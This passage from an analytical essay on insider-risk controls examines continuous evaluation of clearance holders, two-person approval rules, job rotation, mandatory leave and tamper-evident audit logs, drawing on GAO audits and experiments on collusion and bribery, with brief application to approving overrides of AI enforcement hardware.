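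The defenders' most attractive argument is that continuous evaluation offers a chance to help people before they do harm. A clearance holder who gets debt advice may be less open to a bribe later. In the Army pilot, about six in seven of the people with unreported problems kept their clearances, which is consistent with using alerts this way. However, the council's quarterly reports don't give the number of people who received help after an alert, or compare their later conduct with that of similar people who didn't. The benefit may well be real, but there is no good estimate of its size.

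How well continuous evaluation works also depends on how staff expect alerts to be handled. Staff who expect a fair conversation have a reason to report trouble themselves, but those who think an alert will end their careers may hide it, for example by borrowing from someone who doesn't report to credit agencies or by avoiding treatment for a drinking problem. Continuous evaluation could then reduce the visible warning signs without reducing the underlying trouble. Colleagues may still notice, but they often keep their concerns to themselves.

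Deterrence is harder to assess. Someone who knows that an arrest will reach their employer has an extra reason to stay out of trouble, but the employer mainly wants to deter misuse of access, which doesn't appear in the records. The two effects can't be separated using the official figures on alerts. The most relevant evidence comes from the spies who timed their activity around reinvestigations, but the old checks failed to stop them.

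### What the auditors found

In 2017 GAO recommended that ODNI develop measures of how well continuous evaluation performs. ODNI agreed, but put the work off until the programme was fully in place. By March 2021 about three-quarters of the eligible national security workforce had been enrolled, and GAO found that ODNI still hadn't assessed the programme's performance. GAO warned that neither ODNI nor Congress could properly judge whether the programme worked.

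Postponing an evaluation until everyone has joined leaves no unenrolled group for comparison. While enrolment was incomplete, ODNI could have run a randomised trial by enrolling some units a year before the rest.

Congress responded in December 2022 with a law that gave ODNI until June 2023 to develop performance measures, including some for continuous vetting. ODNI and the government's personnel office issued guidance in November 2023, and GAO accepted it as meeting its recommendation on measuring quality. The government now has definitions of good performance, but it may not have reliable data to judge whether it meets them.

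GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee the clearance process in one quarter of fiscal year 2024. They covered seven agencies and included figures on continuous vetting. GAO recalculated each statistic from the agency's own case records. It found 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete, so 191 (63%) were unreliable. Most of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50%.

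GAO didn't choose the seven agencies at random, so the 63% isn't an estimate for the whole government. But these agencies are responsible for reporting on more than 90% of clearance holders. The method may also understate the problem, because GAO checked summaries against case records but couldn't tell whether the records themselves were true. If an agency had carried out 25 investigations and recorded only 10, a summary that gave 10 would have counted as accurate.

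ODNI officials pay close attention to how long agencies take to process clearances, but even there GAO found 86% of the data inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that didn't follow ODNI's guidance and made the process look faster than it was. The method affected 95% of the clearances completed across the government. Officials said they had corrected it for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards. ODNI neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations, but the Performance Accountability Council later said ODNI would address them.

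More recent figures can still be hard to reconcile. For the quarter ending in June 2026, the council's main report puts DCSA's unfinished investigations at 121,000, while its supplement puts them at more than 152,000. The two documents may count different types of case, but neither explains the gap. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) describes the wider vetting reforms as only partially implemented, so some confusion during the changeover is understandable.

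These errors do not show that continuous evaluation fails to detect problems, but they do mean that outsiders should treat the official alert figures with caution. More accurate figures would still leave the main question open, because an agency can count its alerts correctly and process them on time without knowing how many serious problems it missed.

To estimate how often the automated checks miss problems, DCSA could choose 2,000 enrolled people at random from those with no recent alerts and investigate them in the traditional way, with interviews as well as record checks. If investigators found serious problems in 40 of them, the checks would have missed problems in about 2% of apparently clean staff. The sample would almost certainly include too few spies to measure how well the checks detect spying, but it could measure how well they detect addiction, hidden debts and undisclosed foreign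 contacts. Periodic reinvestigations used to provide a crude version of this test for everyone, but DCSA has stopped them, so it would now have to run one deliberately.

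## Two-person rules and multi-party approval

Unlike continuous evaluation, multi-party approval doesn't depend on identifying which staff have become a risk. If a payment needs two people to approve it, an employer can expect nearly every pair to include someone honest, even without knowing who is honest. If 0.2% of staff are thieves, about one random pair in 250,000 would consist of two thieves. This protection assumes that one person's honesty is independent of the other's and that the honest person notices what is going on and objects, and neither assumption is safe.

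### Splitting, watching and approving

An organisation can involve a second person by splitting a task, requiring two people to be present, or requiring a second person's consent. Suppose a clerk wants to steal from his company by inventing a supplier and paying it.

If the company splits the task, the clerk enters new suppliers, a colleague releases payments, and an accountant compares the payments with the invoices. The clerk can invent a supplier but can't pay it. Splitting the task doesn't prevent misuse that fits within one person's share. It also fails if one person ends up with several shares, for example because the clerk releases payments while his colleague is on holiday.

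Requiring two people to be present is more common for physical work. A technician may be allowed into a server room only with an escort, who can object, call for help and give evidence later. The escort is useful only if they can recognise misuse. Someone who doesn't understand the technician's commands could watch a theft without noticing it, and even an expert may not recognise a harmful command until the technician has run it.

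A two-person rule can prevent harm because it requires approval before an action is taken. A payment system, for example, can hold a payment until a second authorised person approves it, and software can enforce this by requiring a cryptographic key from each person. But a manager with 200 requests to approve in a morning may not read any of them, and the rule covers only actions that go through the approval system. Any approver whose consent is essential can also block legitimate work.

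The override of AI enforcement hardware could combine all of these arrangements. One team would write a change to the rules, signers in different places would approve it, and two technicians would install it together wherever installation requires opening an enclosure. Each arrangement depends on the second person being willing to object, and researchers have tested that willingness in the laboratory.

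### Pairs who profit from lying

A partner could discourage lying, because there is someone to disappoint, or encourage it, because there is someone to help. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested this on students in Germany. The first student in each pair rolled a die and reported a result. The second saw that number, then rolled another die and reported a result. Both rolled in private, so nobody could check their reports. If the numbers matched, each student earned that number in euros, so two sixes earned them €6 each. If they didn't match, neither earned anything. The pairs played 20 rounds, and the experimenters paid them for one, chosen at random.

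The 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5% of rounds, whereas honest pairs would match in 16.7%. Both partners lied, with the first players' reports averaging 5.02, compared with 3.5 for honest rolls, and half of the second players claiming a match in all 20 rounds. Another 36 students each played both parts and reported matches in 55% of rounds, so people also cheated alone, but less than pairs did.

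Weisel and Shalvi then paid the second player a flat €1 a round, whether or not the numbers matched. Pairs reported 8.3 matches in 20 rounds instead of 16.3, and the average payout per round fell from €8.56 to €2.80. Giving the flat euro to the first player instead had a similar effect, even though the first player can't produce a match. A repeat with British students gave similar results, and doubling all the payoffs there made no measurable difference.

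This is a good reason to pay signers the same whether they approve or refuse, but flat pay won't be enough on its own. Even with flat pay, pairs reported more than twice as many matches as honest reporting would produce, so some second players lied to benefit a stranger while gaining nothing themselves. Flat pay removes a motive to approve, but real signers should also have a reason to refuse, such as personal liability for approving something improper.

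Unlike the second person in a two-person rule, the second player in the game had no chance to catch the first. The pair were more like two salespeople who share a bonus and report figures that nobody checks than like a manager reviewing a clerk's payment. The experiment shows how a shared profit can influence a pair's behavior, but it doesn't measure how well reviewers do their job.

### The wider set of experiments

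*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental treatments, with 10,923 participants in total, in which groups could lie for money without being punished. The average treatment scored 36% on a scale where 0% meant honest reporting and 100% meant taking the largest possible payout.

Adding a third person to a pair made no clear difference. The estimated effect was about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly 19 points, so a third person could help a good deal or do some harm. Almost all the groups had two or three members, so the data provide very little evidence about a panel of seven or nine signers.

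Leib and colleagues also found no significant difference between groups whose members gained equally from lying and groups whose members gained unequally. This appears to contradict the German results, but the estimate was 10 points less dishonesty with unequal pay, with a margin of error from about 22 points less to 2 points more. In some of the unequal groups, everybody also still profited from lying. In Weisel and Shalvi's own experiment, second players who earned a fixed €6 for any match reported about as many matches as those with an equal share. A signer probably needs to have no stake in approval, rather than just a different stake from the requester's.

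Dishonesty also spread between partners. In the versions of the dice game with equal payoffs, 68% of second players claimed a match every time if their partner always reported a six, compared with 26% of those with other partners. Money may explain part of the gap, because matching a six pays more than matching a two. In one of the pooled experiments, Gross and De Dreu first sorted people into rule followers and rule violators. Pairs of rule followers scored 16%, and pairs of rule violators scored 41%. This gives some support to choosing signers carefully, although a simple laboratory test of rule-following is not a security investigation.

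In an article for *Scientific American*, Leib suggests that managers act on early signs of deceit, make the harm to others more visible, and forgive people who report wrongdoing they took part in. The advice about harm has mixed support. Overall, groups lied about 17 points less when their lies hurt a third party. But in games where people decided one after another, as signers often do, the estimate was that they lied more, though it wasn't statistically significant.

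Forgiving a signer who confesses is more promising for a two-person rule. The other conspirators know that a signer who can confess without punishment could expose them at any time. The pooled experiments didn't test this, because nobody in them could be punished.

### Two officials and a bribe

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to take part in a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found no real evidence for the recommendation, then tested it on 192 participants in Munich.

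One participant played a client, who could send an official up to 12 points. The experimenter tripled whatever the client sent. The official could reject or keep the transfer, and an official who kept it then decided whether to do the client a favour. The favour cost the official 4 points, earned the client 16 and cost the public 24. The public was either other participants in the room or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

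In some groups a single official decided, while in others two officials had to agree. The pair chose separately at first, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

A single official completed the corrupt deal in 25% of cases. If two officials, each with a veto, had decided independently and been as corruptible as the single one, the rate would have fallen to roughly 6%. Instead, pairs completed the deal in 47% of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 42% when they had to share it.

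The pairs were better at profiting from corruption. They tended to refuse the favour after a small bribe and grant it after a large one, which encouraged clients to offer more. Schikora sorted the officials' 132 statements by content. About 56% argued for a strategy that would earn the officials more, and only 12% mentioned the harm to the public. When two officials disagreed at first, they eventually made the corrupt choice 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% with shared ones, although the honest official could have vetoed it every time.

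Pairs seem to have completed more deals than single officials mainly because they could discuss a disagreement and choose again. If the first disagreement had counted as a refusal, the pairs would have completed only 24% and 22% of the deals, about the same as a single official. This assumes that they would have made the same first choices under the stricter rule. The result suggests that the signers of an override should record their decisions separately, before learning what the others decided, and that nobody should be able to press a signer who has refused.

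A strict ban on discussion would stop signers from asking technical questions they may need answered before they can judge a request. They could instead put these questions to an independent expert, who would send every signer the same written answer. If a signer refuses because of a misunderstanding, the requester can submit a corrected request for all the signers to consider afresh.

Schikora's result is weaker evidence against two-person rules than it looks. In this game, a corrupt deal failed if the official refused the bribe, or kept it and did nothing in return. Pairs of officials didn't differ significantly from single officials in how often they refused, but they delivered the favour more often after taking a bribe. That made them more reliable partners for the client, which doesn't mean they were less honest. The organisation still ends up worse off with pairs, since the harm occurs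 only when officials deliver the favour. The study had only 28 pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes principle to the people offering the bribe. It had no effect when they played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Schikora's participants also played repeatedly, but the principle increased corruption among the officials. The effect may depend on which side of the deal the pair is on, though two experiments can't establish that. They do show that adding a second person doesn't always make a decision more honest.

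### How far students resemble signers

Schikora's participants earned about €14 each for a session of under 90 minutes, and none of them could lose a job or go to prison for cheating. People with security clearances have much more to lose, so they would probably cheat less often than students who know nobody can catch them.

Some of the pooled results also suggest that laboratory experiments overstate how dishonest groups are. In Leib and colleagues' data, dishonesty scores averaged 47% for groups in laboratories, 37.5% for groups online and 13% for groups in the field. Most of the field groups were still playing laboratory games. Only two treatments tested everyday conduct, by giving pairs of restaurant diners too much change. Dishonesty also fell by about half a point for each extra year of a group's average age. If that rate held across ages, signers aged 50 would score about 12 points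 lower than students aged 25.

However, an adversary who wants to control AI hardware can offer a signer far more than €6. Doubling the stakes didn't change the British students' behaviour, but experiments with payouts of a few euros can't predict how people respond to a bribe of a million. The participants were also mostly strangers, whereas signers may work together for years. That gives them time to notice when a colleague is in trouble, but also to learn who might agree to collude.

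The adversary will also look for signers who are in debt, resentful or easy to frighten, so the average person's honesty matters less than that of the weakest signers. The experiments are useful for deciding how to pay signers and collect their votes, but their percentages are not estimates of how often a real two-person rule would fail.

### Who chooses the second person

An approver adds little protection if the person making the request can choose them. Suppose ten managers can approve payments and one of them is willing to collude. A dishonest clerk who can choose the approver will go to that manager every time. If the system picks the manager at random, each fraudulent request has a 90% chance of going to an honest one.

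Randomly assigning approvers works only if nobody can repeat the draw. If one of ten managers is corrupt and a clerk can withdraw and resubmit a request, the clerk has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of reaching the corrupt manager within five attempts. The system should therefore send a resubmitted request to the same approver and record every withdrawal.

The staff who run the assignment system are insiders too, because they can steer a request to a particular approver. Someone independent of them can check for this by comparing actual assignments with what chance would produce. If a clerk has made 100 requests, each of the ten managers should have handled about 10 of them. Chance would rarely give one manager more than 20, so a manager who has handled 30 deserves an investigation.

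Independence also depends on who pays and promotes the approver. A junior employee who has to approve the boss's request may have a formal veto, but using it could end their career. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing a project has a reason to approve anything that speeds it up. Two override signers from the same chip manufacturer would be open to a common-cause failure, and their employer might profit from looser rules. Replacing one of them with someone from outside the company would improve security more than adding a third signer from inside it.

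### What the collusion figures show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2026 data show a median loss of $55,000 for frauds with one perpetrator and $324,000 for those with three or more. One plausible explanation is that people colluding can defeat controls that would stop any of them alone. It is also possible that large frauds need more people, or that senior managers, who have access to more money, can also order subordinates to help.

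Figures on the number of perpetrators don't show whether two-person rules failed or whether organisations need more of them. An accomplice may have been a supplier or a friend who never had to approve anything. A lone thief may have worked somewhere without a two-person rule, or may have been senior enough to ignore one. ACFE attributes more than half of all the frauds to missing controls or to people overriding the controls that existed.

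As with other controls, the data leave out the frauds that a two-person rule prevented. The better the rule works, the larger the share of the remaining frauds that involve collusion. Suppose dishonest employees at a group of companies with such a rule plan 22 frauds. The rule stops the 20 employees who act alone, but the other two find a willing approver and succeed. Every fraud that investigators find will then involve collusion, and the rule will look useless even though it stopped 20 of the 22.

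To measure how often a two-person rule fails, an organisation would need to know how many improper requests people made, including those that approvers refused. It could get part of the answer by recording refusals and the reasons for them. It could also plant improper but harmless test requests and count how many are approved. These tests would be a good measure of carelessness but would hardly detect collusion, because someone who approves a test request may be careless without being corrupt.

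### When an extra person weakens security

Adding a person can increase or reduce security, depending on what that person can do. Misuse becomes harder if an action needs the new person's consent as well as everyone else's, but easier if the new person can act alone. Guards are the classic difficulty because they usually have some access to the vault they protect. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, the chance that a team includes a corrupt guard is 0.5% for a team of 5 and nearly 5% for a team of 50.

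The same problem can arise around an override even if the number of required signatures stays fixed. Signers need assistants, deputies, technicians and security staff, any of whom may be able to see a request, alter it before the signers read it, or get hold of the signing equipment. A rule that requires five approvals could create dozens of new insiders, and its designers should count all of them when deciding whether another signer is worth adding.

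Extra reviewers can also make each other careless. Suppose a single reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, so 10% get through. If the organisation adds a second reviewer and each relaxes because they trust the other to be thorough, each might catch only 60%. The share that gets past both is then 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, which is worse than with one reviewer. In this example, two reviewers do better than one only if each catches more than about 68%.

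That calculation assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent. If they have the same training and rely on the same summary of each request, they will tend to miss the same requests, and the second reviewer will add even less. When both trust a misleading summary, the second reviewer adds nothing, even if both are careful.

These problems are largely reasons to run multi-party approval well rather than to abandon it. Reviewers have less excuse to rely on each other if each must write down a reason before seeing the other's decision, and if test requests reveal which of them missed something. They are also less likely to all make the same mistake if they have different employers and separate technical advisers. In laboratory research, Leib and colleagues considered whether people in larger groups feel less responsible for a lie. They found no clear difference between pairs and groups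 of three, but the margin of error was wide, so the result is only weak reassurance.

Test requests can show that a reviewer has stopped paying attention, but they help less with the growing number of insiders, because they won't identify a technician who is waiting for one valuable opportunity. An organisation can reduce that risk only by giving fewer people access, so it should be reluctant to add a signer who brings a large staff.

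## Job rotation and mandatory leave

Job rotation and mandatory leave have a second person take over the job while the first is away. The replacement opens the files, answers the telephone and has little reason to defend decisions that someone else made. Under a two-person rule, the second person works alongside the first and may become a friend or an accomplice.

ACFE gives one figure for both controls, a 49% lower median loss, but they work differently, and each can expose misuse that the other would miss.

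### How each control works

Rotation breaks up relationships. A purchasing manager and a supplier who have dealt with each other for ten years may trust each other to keep quiet about a bribe, but a new manager might report the offer. The new manager will also want to point out any inherited problems before getting blamed for them.

Mandatory leave is too short to end a relationship, but it interrupts frauds that need regular attention. An employee who has stolen a customer's payment may have to answer that customer's questions personally for months, and a substitute may answer them differently. But leave won't expose a theft that needs no further attention, such as copying a secret file.

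Both controls require a replacement who actually does the job. If work piles up until the employee returns from leave, nobody else examines it. Leave also fails if the employee can log in from home or tell the replacement what to do, and rotation loses much of its value if the predecessor keeps all the old cases. The replacement also needs enough time to learn the job and notice what is wrong.

### Loan officers who expect a successor

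The strongest evidence for rotation comes from a large bank in Argentina. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, working paper 2008, journal article 2010) studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its default risk every month, so giving a firm a bad rating could mean admitting that an earlier recommendation had been a mistake.

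The bank recommended that no officer handle the same firm for more than three years. The monthly chance of a handover stayed below 5% for the first two and a half years, then rose above 15% as the three-year mark approached. This timing depended on when the officer took on the firm, which created a natural experiment. To rule out changes in the firms themselves as an explanation, the researchers compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms at the same time.

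The bank's safest rating was 1. At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, when a handover was still unlikely, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after the researchers adjusted for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a successor was about to check the officer's ratings, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1, so the ratings had become far more informative.

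The officers probably hadn't just started to work harder, because a computer's ratings of the same firms, based on documents the officers had to collect every month, didn't improve in the third year. The officers' own ratings improved even for firms they ended up keeping, so expecting a successor was enough to change their behaviour.

The officers' careers help explain why. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. New officers who reported bad news within six months of taking over were not penalized.

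Hertzberg and colleagues describe this choice with a simple model. A skilled officer makes a sound loan with probability *p*, and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *p*. If the loan is bad, a skilled officer notices with probability *q*, and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *q*. The bank can't observe skill and initially assumes each officer has a 50% chance of being skilled. Reporting a bad loan suggests poor lending but good monitoring. When *p* is greater than *q*, the report hurts the officer's reputation overall.

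For example, let *p* be 0.8 and *q* be 0.75, and assume that the loan can't recover. An officer who reports a bad loan lowers the bank's estimate of their skill from 50% to 43%. Without rotation, keeping quiet leaves the estimate at about 50%, so the officer hides the problem. With rotation, the successor has a 50% chance of finding the hidden problem. The estimate falls to 8% if the successor exposes the loan and rises to 62% if not. The average is 35%, which is lower than the 43% from reporting, so the officer does better to report the loan.

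The study provides less evidence about crime. An officer who admits to a disappointing loan loses some clients, but a thief who confesses may go to prison, so rotation gives the thief a much weaker reason to confess. Even among the Argentine officers, the prospect of a successor encouraged honesty only when the handover was near. The difference in default risk between firms rated 1 and 2 was 20 points at the end of the first year and had disappeared a year later.

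### Rotation as a defence against bribery

Bribery often depends on trust, because neither side can go to court if the other breaks the deal. Abbink's experiment *Staff Rotation* (1999, journal version 2004) tested whether changing the partners makes bribery less common. The participants were mostly students in Bonn, and the instructions did not mention bribes.

In each of 30 rounds, a player representing a firm could offer up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to a player representing an official. The experimenter tripled any amount the official accepted. The official then made either a neutral decision or one that favoured the firm. Favouring the firm earned it 20 talers more, cost the official 6, and took 3 from each of the other 16 people in the session. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose their earnings and have to stop playing.

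Abbink paired 54 people with randomly chosen partners in every round and compared them with 18 pairs from an earlier experiment who stayed together. The average offer was 1.65 talers with changing partners and 2.93 with fixed ones. Officials made the harmful decision in 14.3% of rounds with changing partners and 43.3% with fixed ones.

A firm that deals with the same official each time can reward a favour with another bribe in the next round, which gives the official a reason to deliver. With changing partners, officials often took the money and did nothing in return. Rotation therefore made corrupt deals less reliable, but officials still rejected bribes only about as often as those with fixed partners did.

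Later experiments mostly agree that rotation reduces corruption among officials. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours when their partners changed. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, officials had committed themselves to returning the favour for any bribe they accepted. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

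These experiments test an extreme form of rotation, in which people change partners every few minutes and never learn each other's names. In a real organisation, a supplier may have three years to get to know an official, and can ask the departing official whether the successor is open to bribes. Abbink's results are good evidence that breaking up relationships reduces corruption, but they can't show how much a three-year rule would reduce it.

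Rotation is also a poor defence against an abuse that takes only one decision. Abbink notes that bribes have influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though a city and a committee member have no continuing business after the vote. A bribe for a single approval to lift the limits on AI hardware could likewise work without a continuing relationship.

Rotation can even increase the risk of such abuses, because more people hold the post. Four successive holders are about four times as likely as one to include someone corrupt. Each has less time to build up a long fraud, but still has enough to grant a single improper approval.

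### What organisations lose when staff move

A bank in India had a three-year rotation rule similar to the Argentine one, but the result was very different. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied loans by 44 officers in 14 rural branches. Farmers used the loans to grow crops and had to repay them in full after a year. Most of what an officer knew about a farmer was personal, such as whether the farmer was honest or had relatives who could help after a bad harvest.

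Overall, 63% of loans were not repaid by their due date. Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 percentage points more likely to be late than earlier loans. The difference was 18 points for the last three months and 22 points for the last month.

If one of these loans went bad, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower carelessly or the second had failed to follow up, so both could neglect it. Bhowal and colleagues looked separately at loans that officers had expected to hand over but kept because their move was delayed. These were 15 percentage points more likely to be late than loans the officers had always expected to keep. No successor handled these loans, so the first officers' lack of effort is the most likely explanation.

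The same officers became more careful about things a successor could check. Near the end of their terms, they were less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before. The Argentine successors could check much more, because the firms had accounts and made regular interest payments. Rotation seems to improve the parts of a job that leave good records but can damage the parts that depend on personal judgement.

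Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, measured how a loan officer's absence affects borrowers. From 2006 to 2008, they followed about 187,000 clients of BancoEstado, a Chilean bank that lends to very small businesses. During an absence, a client's monthly chance of getting a new loan fell by about a fifth from its usual 6%. Clients who were up to date with their payments also became about a fifth more likely to miss one.

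The absences were for illness, maternity leave, resignation or dismissal. Maternity leave lasted more than four months on average, so two weeks of mandatory leave would probably do less harm. Planning also reduced the harm. More clients borrowed from other banks when their officers fell ill, but not when officers went on maternity leave, partly because those officers had arranged loans for clients beforehand. Officers who resigned usually had a few weeks to brief a successor, and their clients' access to credit hardly changed, although late payments rose.

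The clients of dismissed officers saw the largest fall in new loans, and those already behind on their payments became 12 percentage points more likely to default. Drexler and Schoar suspect that some of these officers had renewed loans to struggling clients to hide their own poor decisions. Some of the losses that appear after a handover may therefore predate it. A manager who sees defaults rise after a rotation should check when the loans went bad before blaming the successor.

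Rotation disrupts work most when it moves people who know things that they can't easily write down and that nobody else can check, such as village lenders or intelligence officers whose informants trust nobody else. It disrupts work much less for cashiers or payments clerks, whose work leaves a full record. People who approve an override on the basis of a written request should be fairly easy to replace, but the engineers who understand the hardware's rules would be much harder.

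### Leave and the two-week guideline

In 1995 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits and supervises many banks, endorsed leave policies that keep staff away from their duties for at least two uninterrupted weeks. *Vacations* (Zavoina, 2021), a briefing for the Oklahoma Bankers Association, explains that this is guidance, not a legal requirement. If a bank doesn't follow it, examiners should encourage the board to review and approve the bank's own policy and exceptions every year.

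Zavoina argues that many embezzlers have to be present to keep false records consistent and answer awkward questions. He describes a bank employee of more than 20 years who rarely took time off. When she went on holiday, her substitute found more than $100,000 missing. In another case, prosecutors alleged in 2021 that an employee of a New York bank had stolen $1.7 million over about 12 years. The scheme was discovered when illness kept her away from work and a customer disputed a debt.

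These cases show that an absence can expose a fraud, but people are more likely to recount them than frauds that survived several holidays. Refusing leave is also a weak warning sign because, as Zavoina points out, dedicated employees often do the same. If everyone must take leave, the employer doesn't have to guess who is stealing.

Oklahoma requires bank staff who are eligible for holiday to be absent for at least five consecutive banking days a year while colleagues do their work. The bank's board and the company that insures the bank against employee fraud must both approve any exception. Zavoina recommends suspending the absentee's login and forbidding calls or emails about work. A week at a conference counts as absence if the employee does none of their normal duties.

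The right length of leave depends on how often a fraud needs the fraudster's attention. The table shows the chance that a leave starting on a random day includes at least one such occasion, assuming these occasions come at regular intervals.

| The fraud needs attention every | Five working days of leave | Ten working days of leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5 working days | 100% | 100% |
| 10 working days | 50% | 100% |
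| 20 working days | 25% | 50% |
| 60 working days | 8% | 17% |

The real detection rates would be lower because the substitute still has to recognise the problem. If employees chose their own dates, they could fit the leave between two such occasions, and every figure below 100% could fall to zero.

### Surprise leave in India and South Korea

In 2021 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, told banks to send staff in sensitive posts on leave without warning. According to ThePrint, the leave must last at least ten working days in a row every year. Staff on leave lose access to all work resources except corporate email, so they could still coach their substitutes.

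Money9's *Banks to send employees in 'sensitive positions' on 'surprise leave'* (2021) links the change to staff who had hidden evidence of fraud before going on leave. Planned absences could plausibly allow this, but the article gives no source. Surprise leave may not have been new, since ThePrint describes the central bank's 2015 guideline as already providing for it, with ten days only as a suggested length. On that account, the main change in 2021 was to make ten days the minimum.

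The 2015 guideline did not prevent a fraud of about 140 billion rupees at Punjab National Bank, which came to light in 2018. Money9 reports that an employee had made false entries for years before anyone caught him. The central bank had told banks to adopt staff rotation and mandatory leave as early as 2011. The controls may have failed, or the bank may not have applied them properly, and each problem would need a different remedy.

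The state-owned Industrial Bank of Korea uses surprise leave on a much larger scale. It orders staff in high-risk jobs to take leave at short notice and audits their work while they are away. Asia Business Daily's *IBK Industrial Bank, Headquarters and Branches Ordered to Take Leave* (2025) reports that 5,206 employees were due to take such leave in 2025, the most in the bank's history. Earlier that year, the bank disclosed 24 billion won of improper lending, in which a loan officer overstated the value of an acquaintance's collateral.

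The record number was only 75 more than in 2024. The bank had already sent about 5,000 people a year on leave since 2023, and the lending scandal emerged anyway. Asia Business Daily reports that an inspection by the financial regulator found further improper loans, but not what the bank's own leave audits found. Leave may also be the wrong control for this kind of abuse. An inflated valuation can stay in a file without the employee doing anything to maintain it, so someone has to revalue the collateral to discover it.

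The evidence for mandatory leave is considerably weaker than the evidence for rotation. These sources provide individual cases and a plausible account of how leave exposes fraud, but none is a causal study, and ACFE's figures don't separate the effect of leave from that of rotation.

The Korean bank could improve on it with a fairly simple trial. It already audits the work of staff on leave, so it could give the same audit to a randomly chosen group who stay at work. If auditors find as many problems in both groups, the absence adds little to what the audit detects. The bank could also plant harmless errors in both sets of files, since real fraud may be too rare for a clear comparison.

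### Dates, length and reviewers

Surprise dates are better for leave because an employee with notice can prepare for the absence. But they also make it harder to brief a substitute, and the Chilean results suggest that clients suffer more when an absence is unplanned. A bank can reduce these problems by training substitutes throughout the year and requiring staff to keep their files ready for a colleague to take over at any time.

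Choosing between predictable and unpredictable dates is harder for rotation. A predictable handover made the Argentine officers more honest but the Indian officers less careful. Bhowal and colleagues found that loans passed to a successor went bad less often if the first officer had moved earlier than scheduled. They call this evidence suggestive at best, since they don't know why those officers moved early. The finding supports a compromise in which staff know the maximum term but not the exact date. For example, a bank could set a limit of three years and pick each officer's handover date at random from the final year.

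Ten working days is a sensible minimum for mandatory leave where the organisation can manage it, since it catches more of the frauds that need attention every few weeks. A small office may only be able to manage five. It can partly make up for the shorter absence by having the substitute check older transactions, which may reveal a fraud even if nothing needs attention that week.

The reviewer should know the absent employee's job well enough to recognise a problem. Like the approver in a two-person rule, the reviewer should not be chosen by that employee or junior to them. Zavoina would sometimes allow two employees in a very small bank to swap jobs, provided they don't advise each other, but a pair who swap every year could agree to ignore each other's thefts. A reviewer from another branch would be safer.

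After a rotation, the successor is well placed to review the predecessor's work, but only for a limited time. In Argentina, successors' ratings were about as informative as their predecessors' final ones, which suggests the successors weren't inventing problems to make themselves look good. An organisation should ask for a signed report on inherited problems within the first six months, before the successor shares responsibility for them and has the same reason as the predecessor to keep quiet.

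## Audit logs and their review

A successor or holiday substitute can examine only what the absent employee left behind, and a dishonest employee may have removed the evidence first. A good audit log is harder to tamper with because the system writes it automatically. Many organisations keep enormous logs, but keeping a log does not by itself stop an insider.

### From an act to a consequence

Suppose a payroll clerk raises her own salary. The log is useful only if the payroll system records the change under her name and neither she nor a friend in the computer department can delete the record unnoticed. Somebody also has to read the record, realise that clerks shouldn't change their own pay, and act on it, for example by reversing the payment or dismissing the clerk.

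Any one of these steps can fail. If the staff share a password, the log shows that someone raised the salary but not who. If the clerk's manager gets a 300-page printout every month, he will probably file it unread. If he finds the change but lets it go to avoid a scene, the clerk learns that being logged has no consequences.

Log review detects an improper change only if every step succeeds, so the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose a log captures 95% of improper changes, 98% of those records stay intact, a reviewer reads 10% of them, and the reviewer recognises half of the improper changes he reads. The organisation then detects about 4.7% of improper changes. Capturing every improper change would raise this only to 4.9%, while reading twice as many entries would raise it to 9.3%. Organisations often buy more logging instead, because storage costs less than a skilled reviewer's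 time.

### Making alteration visible

The administrators who run a log can usually change it, and they may also be the people who could do the most harm. One defence is to link the entries with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but even a tiny change gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches a given fingerprint.

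Each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The table shows three entries with invented four-character fingerprints, though real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Event | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk A logs in | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Clerk A raises the salary of Clerk A | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | Clerk A logs out | b93a | 40d2 |

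If someone changes entry 2 so that Clerk B appears to have raised the salary, its fingerprint becomes, say, e518. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, b93a, so anyone who repeats the calculation will see that the two don't match. The forger can put e518 into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's own fingerprint, which was 40d2. In a longer log, the forger would have to recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry, which a computer can do in seconds.

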